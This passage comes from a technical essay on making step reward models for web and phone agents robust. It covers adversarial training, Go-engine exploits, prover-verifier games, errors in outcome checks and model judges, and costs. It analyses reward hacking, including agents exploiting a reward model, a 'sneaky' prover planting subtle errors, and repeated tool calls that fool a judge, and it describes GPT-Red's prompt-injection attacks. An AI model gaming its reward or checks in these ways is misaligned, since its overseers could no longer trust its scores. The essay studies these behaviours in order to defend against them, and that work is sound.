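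KataGo's value head does nearly the same job as a step reward model whose scores are values, since both estimate the chance of eventual success. The attackers also had to reach their winning positions through legal moves, as an agent can reach only the pages its actions lead to. When Tseng and colleagues retrained KataGo, they mixed attack games with ordinary ones, as a developer would mix hard negatives with ordinary rollouts.

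In some ways a Go program should be easier to defend than a step reward model. A program can score a finished game exactly and with very little compute, while an outcome check on a website may be slow or wrong. KataGo can also compensate for a bad estimate by searching further, which a step reward model that scores an action in one pass cannot do.

But KataGo's task is harder in another respect, because anyone can train an attacker against a published Go program for as long as they like. A step reward model used only in training has to withstand only the developer's policy, and the developer can choose how long to train it, limit the optimisation with a KL penalty, and pause to check outcomes. The useful budget for the fresh-attacker test is therefore the amount of optimisation in one policy run before the next refresh. The Go results are a good reason to doubt that a few rounds of adversarial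 training will make a reward model impossible to exploit, but those rounds could still make it last through a training run.

### Prover-verifier games

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) got more encouraging results with language models in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*. They trained a verifier model to judge solutions to grade-school mathematics problems. A larger model, the prover, wrote the solutions and earned reward when the verifier scored them highly, provided they were correct in its helpful role or wrong in its sneaky role. The sneaky role makes the prover an attacker. Known final answers provided the outcome check.

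In each round, Kirchner and colleagues trained the verifier on equal numbers of right and wrong solutions from the original prover and the provers of all earlier rounds. They then trained the prover against the new verifier. Both models restarted from their original weights each round, so only the verifier's training data carried over between rounds.

The sneaky solutions became subtler. A typical early one claimed that three hours is 150 minutes. In a later one, the prover had to work out how many gallons of paint to buy for 1,150 square feet if each gallon covers 400. It wrote 1,150 divided by 400 as 3.25 instead of 2.875, and the rest of its solution followed correctly from that mistake, so it arrived at four gallons instead of three.

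To test the verifiers, Kirchner and colleagues trained separate attackers that played only the sneaky role or maximised the verifier's score. The attackers generally needed more training steps to exploit verifiers from later rounds. When the verifier had a thousandth of the prover's pretraining compute, some attackers still succeeded until round four. When it had a hundredth, none succeeded within 8,000 steps in any round after the initial one.

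This is the best evidence that a contest can end, in the sense that the verifier withstands fresh attackers within a budget. But the budget was modest, the problems were easy and fairly standardised, and the attackers came from the same model family. Kirchner and colleagues also did not try other common attacks, such as those that use the verifier's gradients.

A verifier with a ten-thousandth of the prover's compute made training unstable, while one as large as the prover did not become more robust over the rounds. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that a prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a similar model, but they can't rule out badly chosen training settings as the cause. This may be a concern for agents, because AgentPRM's policy and reward model start from the same 3-billion-parameter model.

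The attacker's reward mattered too. In the version that worked best, any solution that scored below average received a reward of −1, even if its correctness matched its role, so the prover had to be convincing first. In another version, a solution whose correctness did not match its role received a fixed penalty, and any other solution received the verifier's score as its reward. With this reward, exploits became easier to find between rounds one and three, and did not become harder to find again until round five. The helpful and sneaky solutions had developed different styles, so the verifier could probably separate them without checking the mathematics.

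Kirchner and colleagues also ran a version without roles, in which the prover maximised the verifier's score until fewer than 20% of its answers were correct. They then labelled its solutions and retrained the verifier. This is close to refreshing, except that each round deliberately continues into over-optimisation. In later rounds, over-optimisation generally took longer to appear, but the verifiers' robustness to deliberately sneaky attackers improved only sometimes. Refreshing may therefore fail to protect a reward model against a dedicated attacker but still protect it against ordinary policy training, which would be enough for many developers.

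The contest also left the helpful prover less accurate than one trained only to give correct answers. In *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, Kim and Lee (2026) propose training one model to solve the problem and another to rewrite its solution in a form that is easy to check.

### Matching pennies

Game theory gives one reason why two learners may never settle. In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails. The matcher wins 1 if the coins match and loses 1 if they don't. Suppose the matcher is a reward model that can guard against only one exploit at a time, and the other player is an attacker choosing between two, such as buying too early and browsing forever.

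Let x be the matcher's probability of showing heads minus its probability of showing tails, and let y be the same for the attacker. The matcher's average payoff is xy and the attacker's is −xy. The equilibrium is x = y = 0, where both players choose at random. If both take gradient steps of size η at the same time, then

x_{t+1} = x_t + ηy_t

y_{t+1} = y_t − ηx_t

Squaring both equations and adding them gives

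x²_{t+1} + y²_{t+1} = (1 + η²)(x²_t + y²_t)

The distance from equilibrium therefore grows at every step. The players spiral outward until one of them reaches a limit of 1 or −1, although with extremely small steps they almost trace a circle. For example, if η is 0.1 and the players start at x = 0.1 and y = 0, they complete a turn in about 63 steps, and their distance from the equilibrium grows from 0.1 to about 0.137.

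Their average behaviour is much better. Adding up the first equation over T steps gives

average of y = (x_T − x_0) / (ηT)

Over that turn, y averages about 0.037 / 6.3, or 0.006, and x averages even closer to zero. This is why replaying old opponents helps. A reward model trained only on the latest attacker keeps switching which exploit it guards against, but one trained on attackers from the whole turn gets examples of both exploits about equally often, so its training doesn't favor guarding against one over the other.

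Recent experiments support this for games in which self-play goes in circles. *GARIP* (2026) describes a method that keeps a player close to a running average of its own past policies. In a two-player coin-collecting game, a freshly trained opponent averaged −11.3 against this player and +7.8 against a player held close to a fixed policy. Another method with a moving reference did about as well as the running average. But in a board game where self-play did not go in circles, plain self-play was the hardest to exploit and beat the averaged player 59% to 40%. Averaging can therefore hold back a learner that would have improved steadily without it.

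Matching pennies also exaggerates the problem for a reward model with enough capacity to learn to reject both exploits at once. Circling becomes likely only when correcting one kind of error brings another back.

### A limit on the number of corrections

A different argument gives a reason for optimism. Suppose a developer has N candidate reward models that each label trajectories as successes or failures. One is always right, but the developer doesn't know which. The developer takes a majority vote of the candidates that have made no mistakes so far, and an attacker looks for trajectories where the vote is wrong.

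Whenever the attacker finds one, at least half of the remaining candidates must have been wrong about it. The developer checks the outcome and removes them. After k corrections, at most N / 2^k candidates remain. The perfect candidate is never removed, so this number can't fall below 1, and therefore

k ≤ log₂ N

With a million candidates, the attacker can win at most 19 times. This limit depends on the majority vote. If the developer instead used any single candidate that had made no mistakes so far, each correction might remove only that candidate, and the attacker could win up to N − 1 times.

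### Why the guarantees fail for large networks

The bound is of little use for a large neural network. A model with 7 billion parameters stored in 16 bits each has 2 to the power of 112 billion possible settings, so the bound allows 112 billion corrections. No one can take a vote over that many models, and ordinary training produces only one of them. One wrong label could also eliminate the perfect candidate, and a perfect candidate may not exist, since a trajectory doesn't always contain enough information to judge it. If the scores are values, the right answer for a step also changes with the policy.

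Training also doesn't permanently eliminate a network's wrong hypotheses or make the network generalize as a person would. An amateur Go player who understands one ring attack can defend against its variations, but KataGo had to learn many of them separately.

The averaging result, like APRM's theorems, assumes that each player adjusts its probabilities directly. Averaging the weights of two networks doesn't generally average their behaviour, so developers of a large model would have to keep its old versions and choose among them at random, or hope that training one model on old data has a similar effect.

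Kirchner and colleagues prove their own equilibrium theorem for a game in which the verifier moves first and the prover then chooses its best response. The verifier is at equilibrium exactly when it accepts the helpful prover's solutions, all of which are correct, and rejects every wrong solution. But the proof assumes that provers can produce any solution to any problem, and it gives no method for reaching the equilibrium. The researchers say they have no such guarantee for neural networks.

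### Forgetting old exploits

A retrained reward model could start accepting failures that it had previously learned to reject. In the Go experiments, however, each repaired KataGo network still beat the attackers from all earlier rounds, probably because the training data still contained games from every round. Tseng and colleagues had not planned to keep the old games, which stayed because the data set was large enough to hold them.

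Replay was therefore enough to prevent forgetting in Go, but neither Tseng and colleagues nor Kirchner and colleagues report testing whether forgetting occurs without the old data. Kirchner and colleagues did have to tune how much data they took from each earlier round to make robustness increase.

Weaknesses can also appear without any adversarial training. Wang and colleagues found that attacks on an early KataGo network worked poorly on later ones, and that an attack on the latest network worked poorly on that early one. Ordinary training had apparently removed some weaknesses and created others. A collection of old exploits can't protect against weaknesses that appear later.

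### Attackers that repeat one exploit

Attackers can also keep using a single exploit, and then even many rounds teach the defender little. All nine of Tseng and colleagues' successive attackers captured rings, differing mainly in the size, shape and position of the stones involved. Each attacker started from the previous one, which may explain why they never found another exploit. Yet the Atari attacker, which started before the ring attack had developed, also learned to capture rings.

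Another attacker that started from the same early version found a different weakness in a different KataGo network. It set up positions in which KataGo pointlessly gave away two stones and then could not recapture under the rules. The attacker won 91% of games at 512 visits. A new starting point can therefore uncover a different kind of exploit, but it doesn't always.

In *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) report the clearest evidence of this kind of collapse, from a much larger system at OpenAI. Their attacker writes prompt injections, which are malicious instructions hidden in something an agent reads, such as an email or a web page. The defenders are agents, not reward models, and have to ignore these instructions and finish their tasks. When the attacker trained against a single defender, it often collapsed onto a narrow class of attacks. Training against several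 defenders with different strengths led it to look for each one's particular weaknesses. In a test with nine defenders, attacks that worked on one often failed on others.

When attacker and defender trained together, the attacker did not seem to forget how to break earlier versions of the defender. Later versions of the attacker were almost always better than earlier ones at breaking every version of the defender. An attacker trained against a fixed defender did well mainly against that defender and was more likely to collapse.

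OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks to train its GPT-5.6 model. Later, on tasks held out from training, GPT-Red succeeded in fewer than 4% of its attempts against GPT-5.6. GPT-Red could refine each attack by trying it on the model, but it had been trained only against models up to GPT-5.5. This is strong evidence that the current attacker mostly stopped winning, but KataGo reached the same stage several times before a newly trained attacker beat it. Wallace and colleagues describe robustness as "far from solved" and plan to keep training stronger attackers.

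## Checking that a high-scoring trajectory really failed

In Go, the rules determine who won, but on a website a program or a model has to judge whether the agent completed its task, and it sometimes fails an agent that did. Hard-negative training is especially sensitive to this mistake because it collects trajectories that the reward model scores highly but the outcome check marks as failed, and some of those trajectories actually succeeded.

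### Selecting the check's mistakes

Suppose a developer gathers 10,000 trajectories that the reward model scored above 0.9, and 97% of them really succeeded. The outcome check wrongly marks only 5% of the successes as failures and catches 98% of the real failures.

| | Trajectories | Failed by the check |
|---|---|---|
| Real successes | 9,700 | 485 |
| Real failures | 300 | 294 |

The developer ends up with 779 "hard negatives", and 62% of them are successes.

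The same check does little harm on ordinary rollouts. If the policy succeeds half the time, 10,000 rollouts give 4,900 correctly failed trajectories and 250 wrongly failed ones, so only 5% of the negatives are bad. To see where the difference comes from, let q be the share of candidates that really succeeded, a the share of successes that the check fails, and c the share of failures that it catches. The ratio of wrong negatives to right ones is

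[q / (1 − q)] × [a / c]

The first factor depends on which trajectories the developer selects, and rises from 1 to 32 when the developer keeps only the high-scoring ones. The second depends on the check and is 0.051 in both cases.

The share of collected negatives that are actually successes also rises as the reward model improves. If 99% of the high-scoring trajectories are successes, 83% of the collected negatives are wrong. A loop that works well in its first round could therefore start to damage the reward model in its third. Since these wrong labels produce gradients as large as those of real hard negatives, the model would learn to give low scores to whatever kind of good work the check wrongly marks as failed.

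An attacker can help by lowering q. If 90% of its high-scoring trajectories are real failures, fewer than 1% of the collected negatives are wrong. This is a reason to prefer an attacker to mining the policy's ordinary rollouts. But an attacker that is rewarded whenever the check rejects a high-scoring trajectory can learn to exploit the check, for instance by doing the task properly and then reporting the answer in a format the check doesn't accept.

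### How often outcome checks are wrong

Real checks are often much worse than the one in the example. *AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad et al., 2025) compared expert labels for 1,302 trajectories from five web benchmarks with the verdicts of the benchmarks' own programs. When a program accepted a trajectory, the experts agreed 83.8% of the time. But the programs rejected 44.1% of the trajectories the experts judged successful. For example, one WebArena task asks for the closest national park to the largest city in Maine. An agent that answers "Acadia National Park" in a full sentence fails, because the program accepts only the name.

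If the invented example used a check like this, 93% of the hard negatives would be successes, even if the check caught every failure. However, the 44% may be too high. In *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026) reviewed 30 trajectories that the experts had called successful and disagreed with that label for 8.

Two later audits reviewed runs that benchmarks had marked as failures. *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite* (Gan, He and colleagues, 2026) ran GPT-5.5 on 165 web tasks in four settings. The benchmark's program marked 15.5% to 24.6% of the successful runs as failures, and 8% to 11% of the runs it marked as failures had succeeded. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2026) found a similar share, 10.7%, among 150 runs marked as failures across five benchmarks.

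The rate of one wrong label in ten applies to ordinary failures, before anyone selects the high-scoring ones. With the error rates that Gan and colleagues measured, 83% to 89% of the hard negatives in the example would actually be successes. Neither audit reviewed runs that had passed, so the audits don't show how many failures the programs miss.

How often a program marks correct work as failed depends heavily on how it checks the result. Dong and colleagues found this error in 5 of 23 failed WebArena runs, where many checks compare text, and in none of 24 from WorkArena, where programs look up records in a business system, though both samples are small. A further 4.7% of all the failures came from broken tasks. In one, the agent had to report the battery percentage of a virtual machine that had no battery. The agent did fail, but training a reward model to score its steps low would teach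 the model nothing useful.

Developers can repair such programs. *WebArena Verified* (El hattami, Thakkar and colleagues, 2025) audits all 812 WebArena tasks, replaces text matching with comparisons that tolerate differences in format, and checks the website's stored data when a task should change it. These changes reduced wrongly failed runs by about 11% for one agent. XLANG fixed more than 300 issues in OSWorld, its desktop benchmark. Dong and colleagues used runs from the repaired version and still found that 8 of 57 runs marked as failures had succeeded.

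### Model judges

Many tasks have no checking program, so developers ask a language model to judge the run. Rosset and colleagues compared three judges with human labels on 140 web trajectories. The last two columns below are calculated from the measured error rates using the formula above.

| Judge | Successes wrongly failed | Failures caught | Wrong negatives if 97% of candidates succeed | Wrong negatives if 50% succeed |
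|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager's judge, GPT-4o | 24% | 55% | 93% | 30% |
| WebVoyager's judge, GPT-5.2 | 44% | 90% | 94% | 33% |
| WebJudge, o4-mini | 33% | 78% | 93% | 30% |
| WebJudge, GPT-5.2 | 57% | 93% | 95% | 38% |
| Universal Verifier, GPT-5.2 | 32% | 99% | 91% | 24% |

With a stronger model, both older judges accepted fewer failures but rejected many more successes, which made them less suitable for collecting hard negatives. Rosset and colleagues designed the Universal Verifier to almost never accept a failure, and when they let an AI system tune it, they undid any change that made this error more common. That priority makes sense when a verdict serves as a reward or selects trajectories for the agent to imitate, but rejected successes are the greater concern for a developer who wants negatives.

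The human labellers may have mislabelled some of the rejected successes. In a second set of 106 trajectories, annotators changed 16.6% of their verdicts after reading the Universal Verifier's reasoning, nearly always because it described a failure they had missed. They may also have accepted the reasoning too easily.

### Adding a second check

The developer in the invented example could put the 779 collected trajectories through a second check with the same error rates and keep only those that fail again. If the two checks' errors are independent, 24 successes and 288 failures remain, and the share of wrong negatives falls from 62% to 8%. But if the second check repeats half of the first one's errors, about 243 successes remain and the share is still 46%.

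The second check should therefore work differently from the first. A text-matching program pairs well with a model that reads the answer, since the model would probably accept the sentence about Acadia. The weakness of model judges is that they accept the agent's own claims. Lù and colleagues describe an agent that opened the wrong product and wrote that it was the right one, and the judge accepted this. When the judge is the second check, this mistake discards a good negative but doesn't add a wrong one.

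It also helps to ask the judge about one specific mistake. In *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026) had one model propose errors in a mathematical solution and another decide whether each error was real and serious enough to invalidate the solution. They aimed to reject as many invalid solutions as possible while wrongly rejecting few valid ones, which is also the right goal for hard negatives. With wrong rejections limited to 5% on a set of competition problems, a vote among ordinary judgements rejected 38% of invalid solutions, while the two-stage method rejected 70%, and 90% after they trained the second model. For the sneaker, the first model would propose that the shoe isn't waterproof, and the second would only have to check the product page.

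*VeriCUA* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) presents a verifier that abstains when it can't reach a verdict. It lists a task's requirements, then inspects the machine after the agent has finished, reading files and databases as well as the screen. It declares a requirement unmet only when separate probes agree. On OSWorld, it reached a verdict on 78% of runs.

If abstentions count as failures, VeriCUA marked 28.7% of real successes as failures. Its published error rates imply that most of these were abstentions, and that it gave firm failure verdicts to about two thirds of real failures but only about 2% to 3% of real successes. Using only firm verdicts would lower the share of wrong negatives in the invented example from 92% to roughly 55%, before any second check. However, Sun and colleagues used OSWorld's own programs as the reference, so their results can't reveal mistakes that VeriCUA and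 those programs share.

Developers can measure a check's errors before they rely on it. *Veritas* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tested checking programs on attempts whose correctness was already known, such as a reference solution, an empty attempt, and a good run with its last database change removed. Programs written by AI systems erred mainly by rejecting correct solutions. For hard negatives, the most useful test would be a set of correct attempts with different routes and differently worded answers. People should also read a sample of the collected negatives. Fifty would be more than enough to notice if most of them were successes.

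### What the systems used instead of the truth

| System | What decides that a negative is bad | Likely mistake |
|---|---|---|
| AgentPRM, Co-Evolving Agents | The environment's program | Fails good work that it doesn't recognise |
| UI-Genie | Recorded actions, or its own reward model | Fails valid alternatives, or repeats the model's errors |
| SurfPRM | Rules for making wrong actions, filtered by a stronger model | Keeps some valid actions |
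| Adv-RM | A second reward model that dislikes the answer | Misses errors that both models share |
| APRM | Comparison with a known correct step | Fails other correct steps |
| SPC | Whether a solver can still finish from the step | Fails steps that the solver is too weak to use |
| Prover-verifier games | Known final answers | Passes bad reasoning that ends in the right answer |

The environment's program and the known answers are the safest of these because their errors don't depend on the reward model, but many real agent tasks lack them.

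Adv-RM provides the most direct measurement of wrong labels among high-scoring negatives. Judging by the human reviews, at most about a fifth of its attacks were doubtful, far below 62%, probably because its attacker mostly produced bad answers. SurfPRM found that 12% of the actions it labeled wrong were valid, but it sampled from all its pairs, and the share could be higher among the actions that a reward model scores highly.

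### From a failed trajectory to step labels

A step reward model needs a label for each step, and many steps in a failed trajectory are sound. Labelling them all as bad is the easiest choice, but it penalises those sound actions. Gan and colleagues tracked progress through each run and found that agents often made their largest gains in the first few actions, even in runs that failed. In the human-labelled benchmark that accompanies *SeekJudge*, only about 500 of roughly 5,000 steps are errors. Even if half of the trajectories had failed and contained all the errors, four fifths of the steps in those failures would be sound.

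AgentPRM's targets avoid this for early steps by averaging over failures and successes that begin the same way. If 600 of 1,000 rollouts that start with a certain search succeed, the search gets a target of 0.6. Adding 500 hard negatives that start with the same search, without successes to balance them, lowers the target to 0.4, although the search is as good as before.

Continuation rollouts avoid this by testing each step separately. In UI-Genie, Xiao and colleagues accept a step if any of five continuations succeeds. A step from which the agent has a 10% chance of success gets the wrong label if all five fail, which happens with probability

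0.9⁵ = 0.59

UI-Genie would reject a step 59% of the time if each continuation from it had a 10% chance of success, and 17% of the time if that chance were 30%. To reject the 10% step less than 5% of the time, a developer would need 29 continuations, each a partial run on a phone.

Errors in judging the continuations have the opposite effect. Suppose the judge accepts 18% of failed runs, the rate assumed earlier for UI-Genie's reward model, which judges its own outcomes. A step from which success is impossible would still get a positive label 63% of the time, because the judge has to accept only one of the five failed continuations.

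If the scores are meant to be values, the fraction of successful continuations is a better target than a yes-or-no label. With a perfect judge, UI-Genie's rule gives the step with a 10% chance of success an average target of 0.41, while the fraction averages 0.1. The fraction is noisy for any single step, but the noise averages out over many similar steps.

The alternative is to find the mistake in the trajectory. Gan and colleagues marked the earliest action, omission or false belief that materially reduced the chance of finishing the task, and did not count harmless exploration as an error. The Universal Verifier likewise avoids penalising later steps for one early error, and avoids counting a login wall or an out-of-stock product against the agent.

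Locating and explaining a mistake is harder than noticing that a run failed. In the audit by Dong and colleagues, two model judges agreed fairly well on whether a failure was genuine (Cohen's kappa of 0.71) but much less on its cause (0.41). A cautious developer could label only the mistakes that judges agree on and leave the failed run's other steps out of the training data.

### Rules for repeated and empty actions

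Some bad steps are easy to identify without a model. Repeating an action that changed nothing was the main fault in 36 of the 122 genuine failures that Dong and colleagues diagnosed. One agent clicked "ALL RESULTS" 27 times while the page still showed no results. A short program can find such loops if it allows for pages that are still loading.

Wang, Friedland and colleagues (2026), in *Lean4AgenticRL*, use rules of this kind to train agents that write software and work in a command-line terminal. Their system divides each run into stages, such as finding a bug and testing a repair, and rewards the agent for completing them. A language model judges some stages, and an agent could fool it by repeating the same test command to look as though it were fixing and retesting. So they added rules that penalise individual tool calls for repeating the previous call, doing nothing, or similar tricks.

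The reward for a step starts at 1 if the run succeeded and −1 if it failed. Completing the stage adds 0.5 in a successful run and 0.2 in a failed one, and not completing it subtracts the same amount. If the step breaks a rule, its reward drops to −1 unless it is already lower. An empty command in a completed stage of a successful run therefore gets −1 instead of 1.5. Obeying the rules adds no reward, so the agent can't collect reward by making many harmless calls.

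These stage and tool-call rewards apply only when none of the agent's attempts at a task succeed or at least 75% do. Otherwise, every step receives only the outcome reward. The resulting models beat their starting models by an average of 9.89% across three benchmarks, but that gain comes from the whole system, including the stage rewards.

Rules like these could supply reliable negative labels for a step reward model, even within successful trajectories. They would catch an agent that keeps reopening the same product page but miss the purchase of the wrong shoe, because every action in that purchase is different and has an effect.

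### Milestones from successful runs

Milestones can supply the positive labels needed for a failed trajectory. Zheng, Mo and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Milestone Reward for GUI Agents*, train phone agents with a method called ADMIRE. When the agent completes a task, a language model extracts a list of milestones from the run, which are key events such as clicking the search button. In later attempts, ADMIRE rewards a step if the description of its action is similar enough to the next milestone. When the agent finds a better route, the language model updates the list.

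In a successful run, only the steps that reach a milestone earn this reward. In a failed run, every step earns the fraction of milestones that the agent reached, and steps that reached a milestone also earn a bonus. The fraction is the same for good and bad steps, so it doesn't show where the agent went wrong, but the bonus marks steps that probably shouldn't count as negatives.

The table shows success rates on AndroidWorld, a set of phone tasks.

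| Training reward | 3-billion-parameter agent | 7-billion-parameter agent |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18.1% | 32.8% |
| Outcome only | 26.7% | 39.7% |
| Process reward | 27.5% | 36.2% |
| ADMIRE | 31.0% | 44.0% |

ADMIRE did best with both agents, but it beat outcome rewards by only about five tasks out of 116. Zheng and colleagues emphasise the hardest tasks, where success was 19.0% (four of 21 tasks) with ADMIRE, 9.5% (two) with outcome rewards and 14.3% (three) with no training. Counts this small are weak evidence.

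ADMIRE still relies partly on learned models, because a language model writes the milestones and a small neural network measures the similarity between texts. The match also depends on the description of an action rather than its effect on the phone, so a tap that missed its button could still earn the reward. For hard-negative training, checking the state of the app where possible would be safer, for example whether the basket contains the right size. Even then, a missed milestone shouldn't count as a mistake, because the agent may have found a route that no earlier successful run took.

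## Cost compared with refreshing

Extra checks make hard negatives safer to train on, but they also make each one more expensive. A developer who uses an attacker has to search for candidate failures, run them in the environment, check their outcomes, label their steps and retrain the reward model. Some candidates turn out not to be hard negatives, so the cost of each usable one is

(search + environment + outcome check) / u + labelling + retraining / N

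The costs in the first bracket are per candidate, u is the share of candidates that are hard negatives, and N is the number of negatives used in one retraining. Refreshing avoids some of these costs by using rollouts that policy training needs anyway.

| Cost | Attacking | Refreshing |
|---|---|---|
| Search | Training and running the attacker | Free, because policy training does the searching |
| Environment steps | New rollouts | Free if the policy already trains on live rollouts |
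| Outcome checks | At least one per candidate | Free if every rollout already gets one |
| Step labels | Continuation rollouts or a judge | The same, unless averages over rollouts are good enough |
| Retraining | Every round | Every refresh |

AgentPRM gets nearly all of these savings. Its 10,000 rollouts per iteration both train the reward model and supply the states for training the policy. Choudhury gets the step labels by averaging the rollouts' outcomes.

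Ordinary rollouts yield few hard negatives (a low u). At the 8.3% success rate that Bukharin and colleagues measured for an over-optimised policy, a developer would need about 12 answers for each hard negative, compared with about four from Adv-RM's attacker. However, the attacker's answers always require extra compute, and the policy's may not.

### Rollouts, labels and retraining

Environment steps matter much more for a web agent than for a chat model. *WEBSERV* (2025) describes a system for training web agents on self-hosted sites. One training step takes about 12 minutes and collects 200 rollouts averaging 11 turns, so 10,000 rollouts take about ten hours. The system seems to use about 64 GPUs, so those rollouts would take roughly 640 GPU-hours, including the policy updates.

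Step labels can cost even more. Suppose a developer labels an 11-turn trajectory by running five continuations from each of its ten intermediate steps, as UI-Genie does for failed runs. If each continuation lasts as long as the original had left, the total is

5 × (10 + 9 + … + 1) = 275 turns

That is as many turns as 25 complete rollouts. Labelling 1,000 trajectories from an attacker this way would take about 25 hours at WEBSERV's speed. It could take longer, because each continuation needs an environment in the right state. *The Rollout Infrastructure Tax in Coding-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) measured how time is spent in coding-agent rollouts. With lightweight containers, most of the time went to the agent's actions and to setup, but more strongly isolated environments took longer to start and become ready. A model that locates the mistake in a trajectory avoids these extra runs,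 but some of its labels will be wrong.

Training computer-use agents takes even more compute. *CUA-Gym* (2026) reports that 1,000 training steps with a 35-billion-parameter model took five days on 192 GPUs, or about 23,040 GPU-hours. Rollouts accounted for most of this, and the GPUs that update the policy were often idle until episodes finished. Retraining a reward model during those gaps might therefore add little to the total, but an attacker that needed as many rollouts as the policy would nearly double it.

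Pathmanathan and Huang tried fine-tuning an existing reward model on the failures they had found, which takes less compute than training a new one on all the data. But full retraining preserved the model's ordinary accuracy better.

Old data also accumulate with refreshing, just as an attacker's negatives do. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, refreshed chat reward models over four iterations and got by far the best results by keeping the data from every iteration. If each iteration adds n examples, the four retrainings process n + 2n + 3n + 4n = 10n examples, compared with 4n if each uses only the newest data.

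### GPU-hours for Adv-RM and APRM

Bukharin and colleagues report that two rounds of Adv-RM took 672 GPU-hours, compared with 224 for ordinary training, all on Nvidia A100s. Training a reward model took 4 hours on 8 GPUs, or 32 GPU-hours. Training a policy or an attacker took 12 hours on 16 GPUs, or 192 GPU-hours each. The total of 672 fits three reward models, two attackers and one final policy. On that count, it excludes training the comparison model, which would add at least 32 GPU-hours for a developer who didn't already have one.

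The same unit costs give an estimate for refreshing, which Bukharin and colleagues did not test. In the third row below, the developer pauses a single policy run twice to retrain the reward model. In the fourth, the policy exploits the reward model each time, and the developer restarts policy training from the beginning.

| Training | Reward models | Attackers | Policies | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
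| Ordinary | 1 | 0 | 1 | 224 |
| Adv-RM, two rounds | 3 | 2 | 1 | 672 |
| Two refreshes, policy continues | 3 | 0 | 1 | 288 |
| Two refreshes, policy restarts | 3 | 0 | 3 | 672 |

Refreshing therefore costs less than half as much as Adv-RM if it catches exploits early, but at least as much if it catches them only after they have ruined the policy. Neither estimate includes the cost of labeling the policy's new answers, which refreshing requires and Adv-RM does not.

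Restarting the policy is sometimes necessary. Wolf and colleagues trained a small policy of 410 million parameters, using a much larger reward model in place of human judges. Restarting from the original policy in each iteration worked reliably, while policies that continued from an over-optimised predecessor often failed to recover. AgentPRM's policy continued successfully through three iterations, but Choudhury stopped each iteration at about the point where a similar run had begun to deteriorate. Even with restarts, a little over-optimisation remained after four iterations in Wolf and colleagues' experiments, and most methods gained little after the third.

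The figures for APRM look much more favourable to attacking. Juneja and colleagues give about 72 GPU-hours for APRM and 60 for ReST-MCTS, the rollout-trained reward model. (The preprint calls this an increase of 0.25 times, but these numbers give 0.20.)

Adv-RM's ratio of 3 and APRM's ratio of 1.2 use different baselines. Adv-RM's baseline is one round of ordinary training, including the policy. APRM's baseline is a reward model that already learns from tree search, and neither figure in its ratio includes policy training. If Adv-RM's figures also left out training the final policy, they would be 480 and 32, a ratio of 15.

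APRM's attacker also takes less compute to train. It learns alongside the reward model in a single run and rewrites one step at a time, while Adv-RM trains a new attacker in each round to write whole answers.

Neither figure covers running a live environment, because both attackers only write text. An attacker for a web agent would have to load pages, make purchases on a test site and reset the site afterwards. The published ratios are therefore a poor guide to the resources such an attacker would need.

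### An exploit found in one rollout in 10,000

Whether refreshing catches an exploit early depends on how common the exploit is and how quickly policy training makes it more common. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a shopping agent buys a product without choosing a size in 1 of every 10,000 rollouts, and the reward model scores this behaviour at 0.95 and everything else the agent does at 0.35.

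The chance that 10,000 rollouts contain at least one example is

1 − (1 − 0.0001)^10,000 ≈ 0.63

So a refresh misses the exploit 37% of the time. The developer would need about 30,000 rollouts for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. And a single example may barely change a reward model that trains on 10,000 trajectories, so the 63% chance that a refresh catches the exploit is an optimistic estimate of the chance that it fixes the problem.

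To see what policy training does with the exploit, let V(a) be the score for behaviour a, π₀ the reference policy and β the weight of the KL penalty. Training looks for the probabilities π(a) that maximise

Σ π(a)V(a) − β Σ π(a) ln [π(a) / π₀(a)]

The probabilities must add up to 1. Adding a multiplier λ for this constraint and setting the derivative with respect to π(a) to zero gives

V(a) − β ln [π(a) / π₀(a)] − β − λ = 0

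The terms β and λ are the same for every behaviour, so they only affect a scaling factor Z that makes the probabilities add up to 1:

π(a) = π₀(a) e^(V(a)/β) / Z

Juneja and colleagues derive the same formula for APRM's players. Dividing the exploit's probability by that of all other behaviour removes Z. Training therefore multiplies the exploit's odds by

e^(difference in score / β)

The difference is 0.95 − 0.35 = 0.6. With β = 0.05, the exploit's odds grow by a factor of e^(0.6/0.05) = e¹², or about 163,000, from roughly 1 in 10,000 to 16 to 1. The exploit then makes up 16.3 / 17.3, or 94%, of the policy's behaviour.

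| KL weight | Odds multiplied by | Exploit's final share | Expected number in the next 10,000 rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 20 | 0.2% | 20 |
| 0.1 | 403 | 3.9% | 388 |
| 0.065 | 10,200 | 50% | 5,050 |
| 0.05 | 163,000 | 94% | 9,420 |

Halving the KL weight from 0.1 to 0.05 turns the exploit from a minor problem into the policy's dominant behavior. A developer who weakens the KL penalty to speed up learning may therefore see nothing wrong until the policy suddenly collapses.

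At a weight of 0.2, refreshing works well. The first 10,000 rollouts may miss the exploit, but the next batch contains about 20 examples, while the exploit makes up only 0.2% of the policy's behaviour. Without a refresh, it would stay at 0.2% as long as the reference policy stayed fixed, so neither method matters much unless the failure is dangerous. But with AgentPRM's moving reference, each iteration would multiply the exploit's odds by another 20 if the reward model kept its error, and the exploit would reach 94% after four iterations here too.

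At a weight of 0.05, refreshing only between complete training runs is too late if the first batch misses the exploit or contains too few examples to correct it. The next batch would have thousands of examples, but all from a damaged policy. Refreshing during the run would help. If the exploit's log-odds rose steadily, its share would be 3.9% halfway through training and 45% at three quarters. A sample of 1,000 rollouts at the halfway point would contain about 39 examples, and most of the policy's behaviour would still be normal. Real training may be less gradual, since a policy can't reinforce an exploit until it samples it, and may then adopt it quickly.

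An attacker is most useful when the exploit is too rare to appear in the first batch, the penalty is weak and refreshes are far apart. Even then, the damage it prevents has to justify the compute it uses. By Adv-RM's figures, an attack takes as much compute as a complete policy run. If its only benefit were to avoid wasting one run, it would save as much compute as it used only if that run were certain to fail without it. An attack is easier to justify if several policy runs use the same reward model, or if nobody would notice the failure before deployment.

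### Competition from honest behaviour

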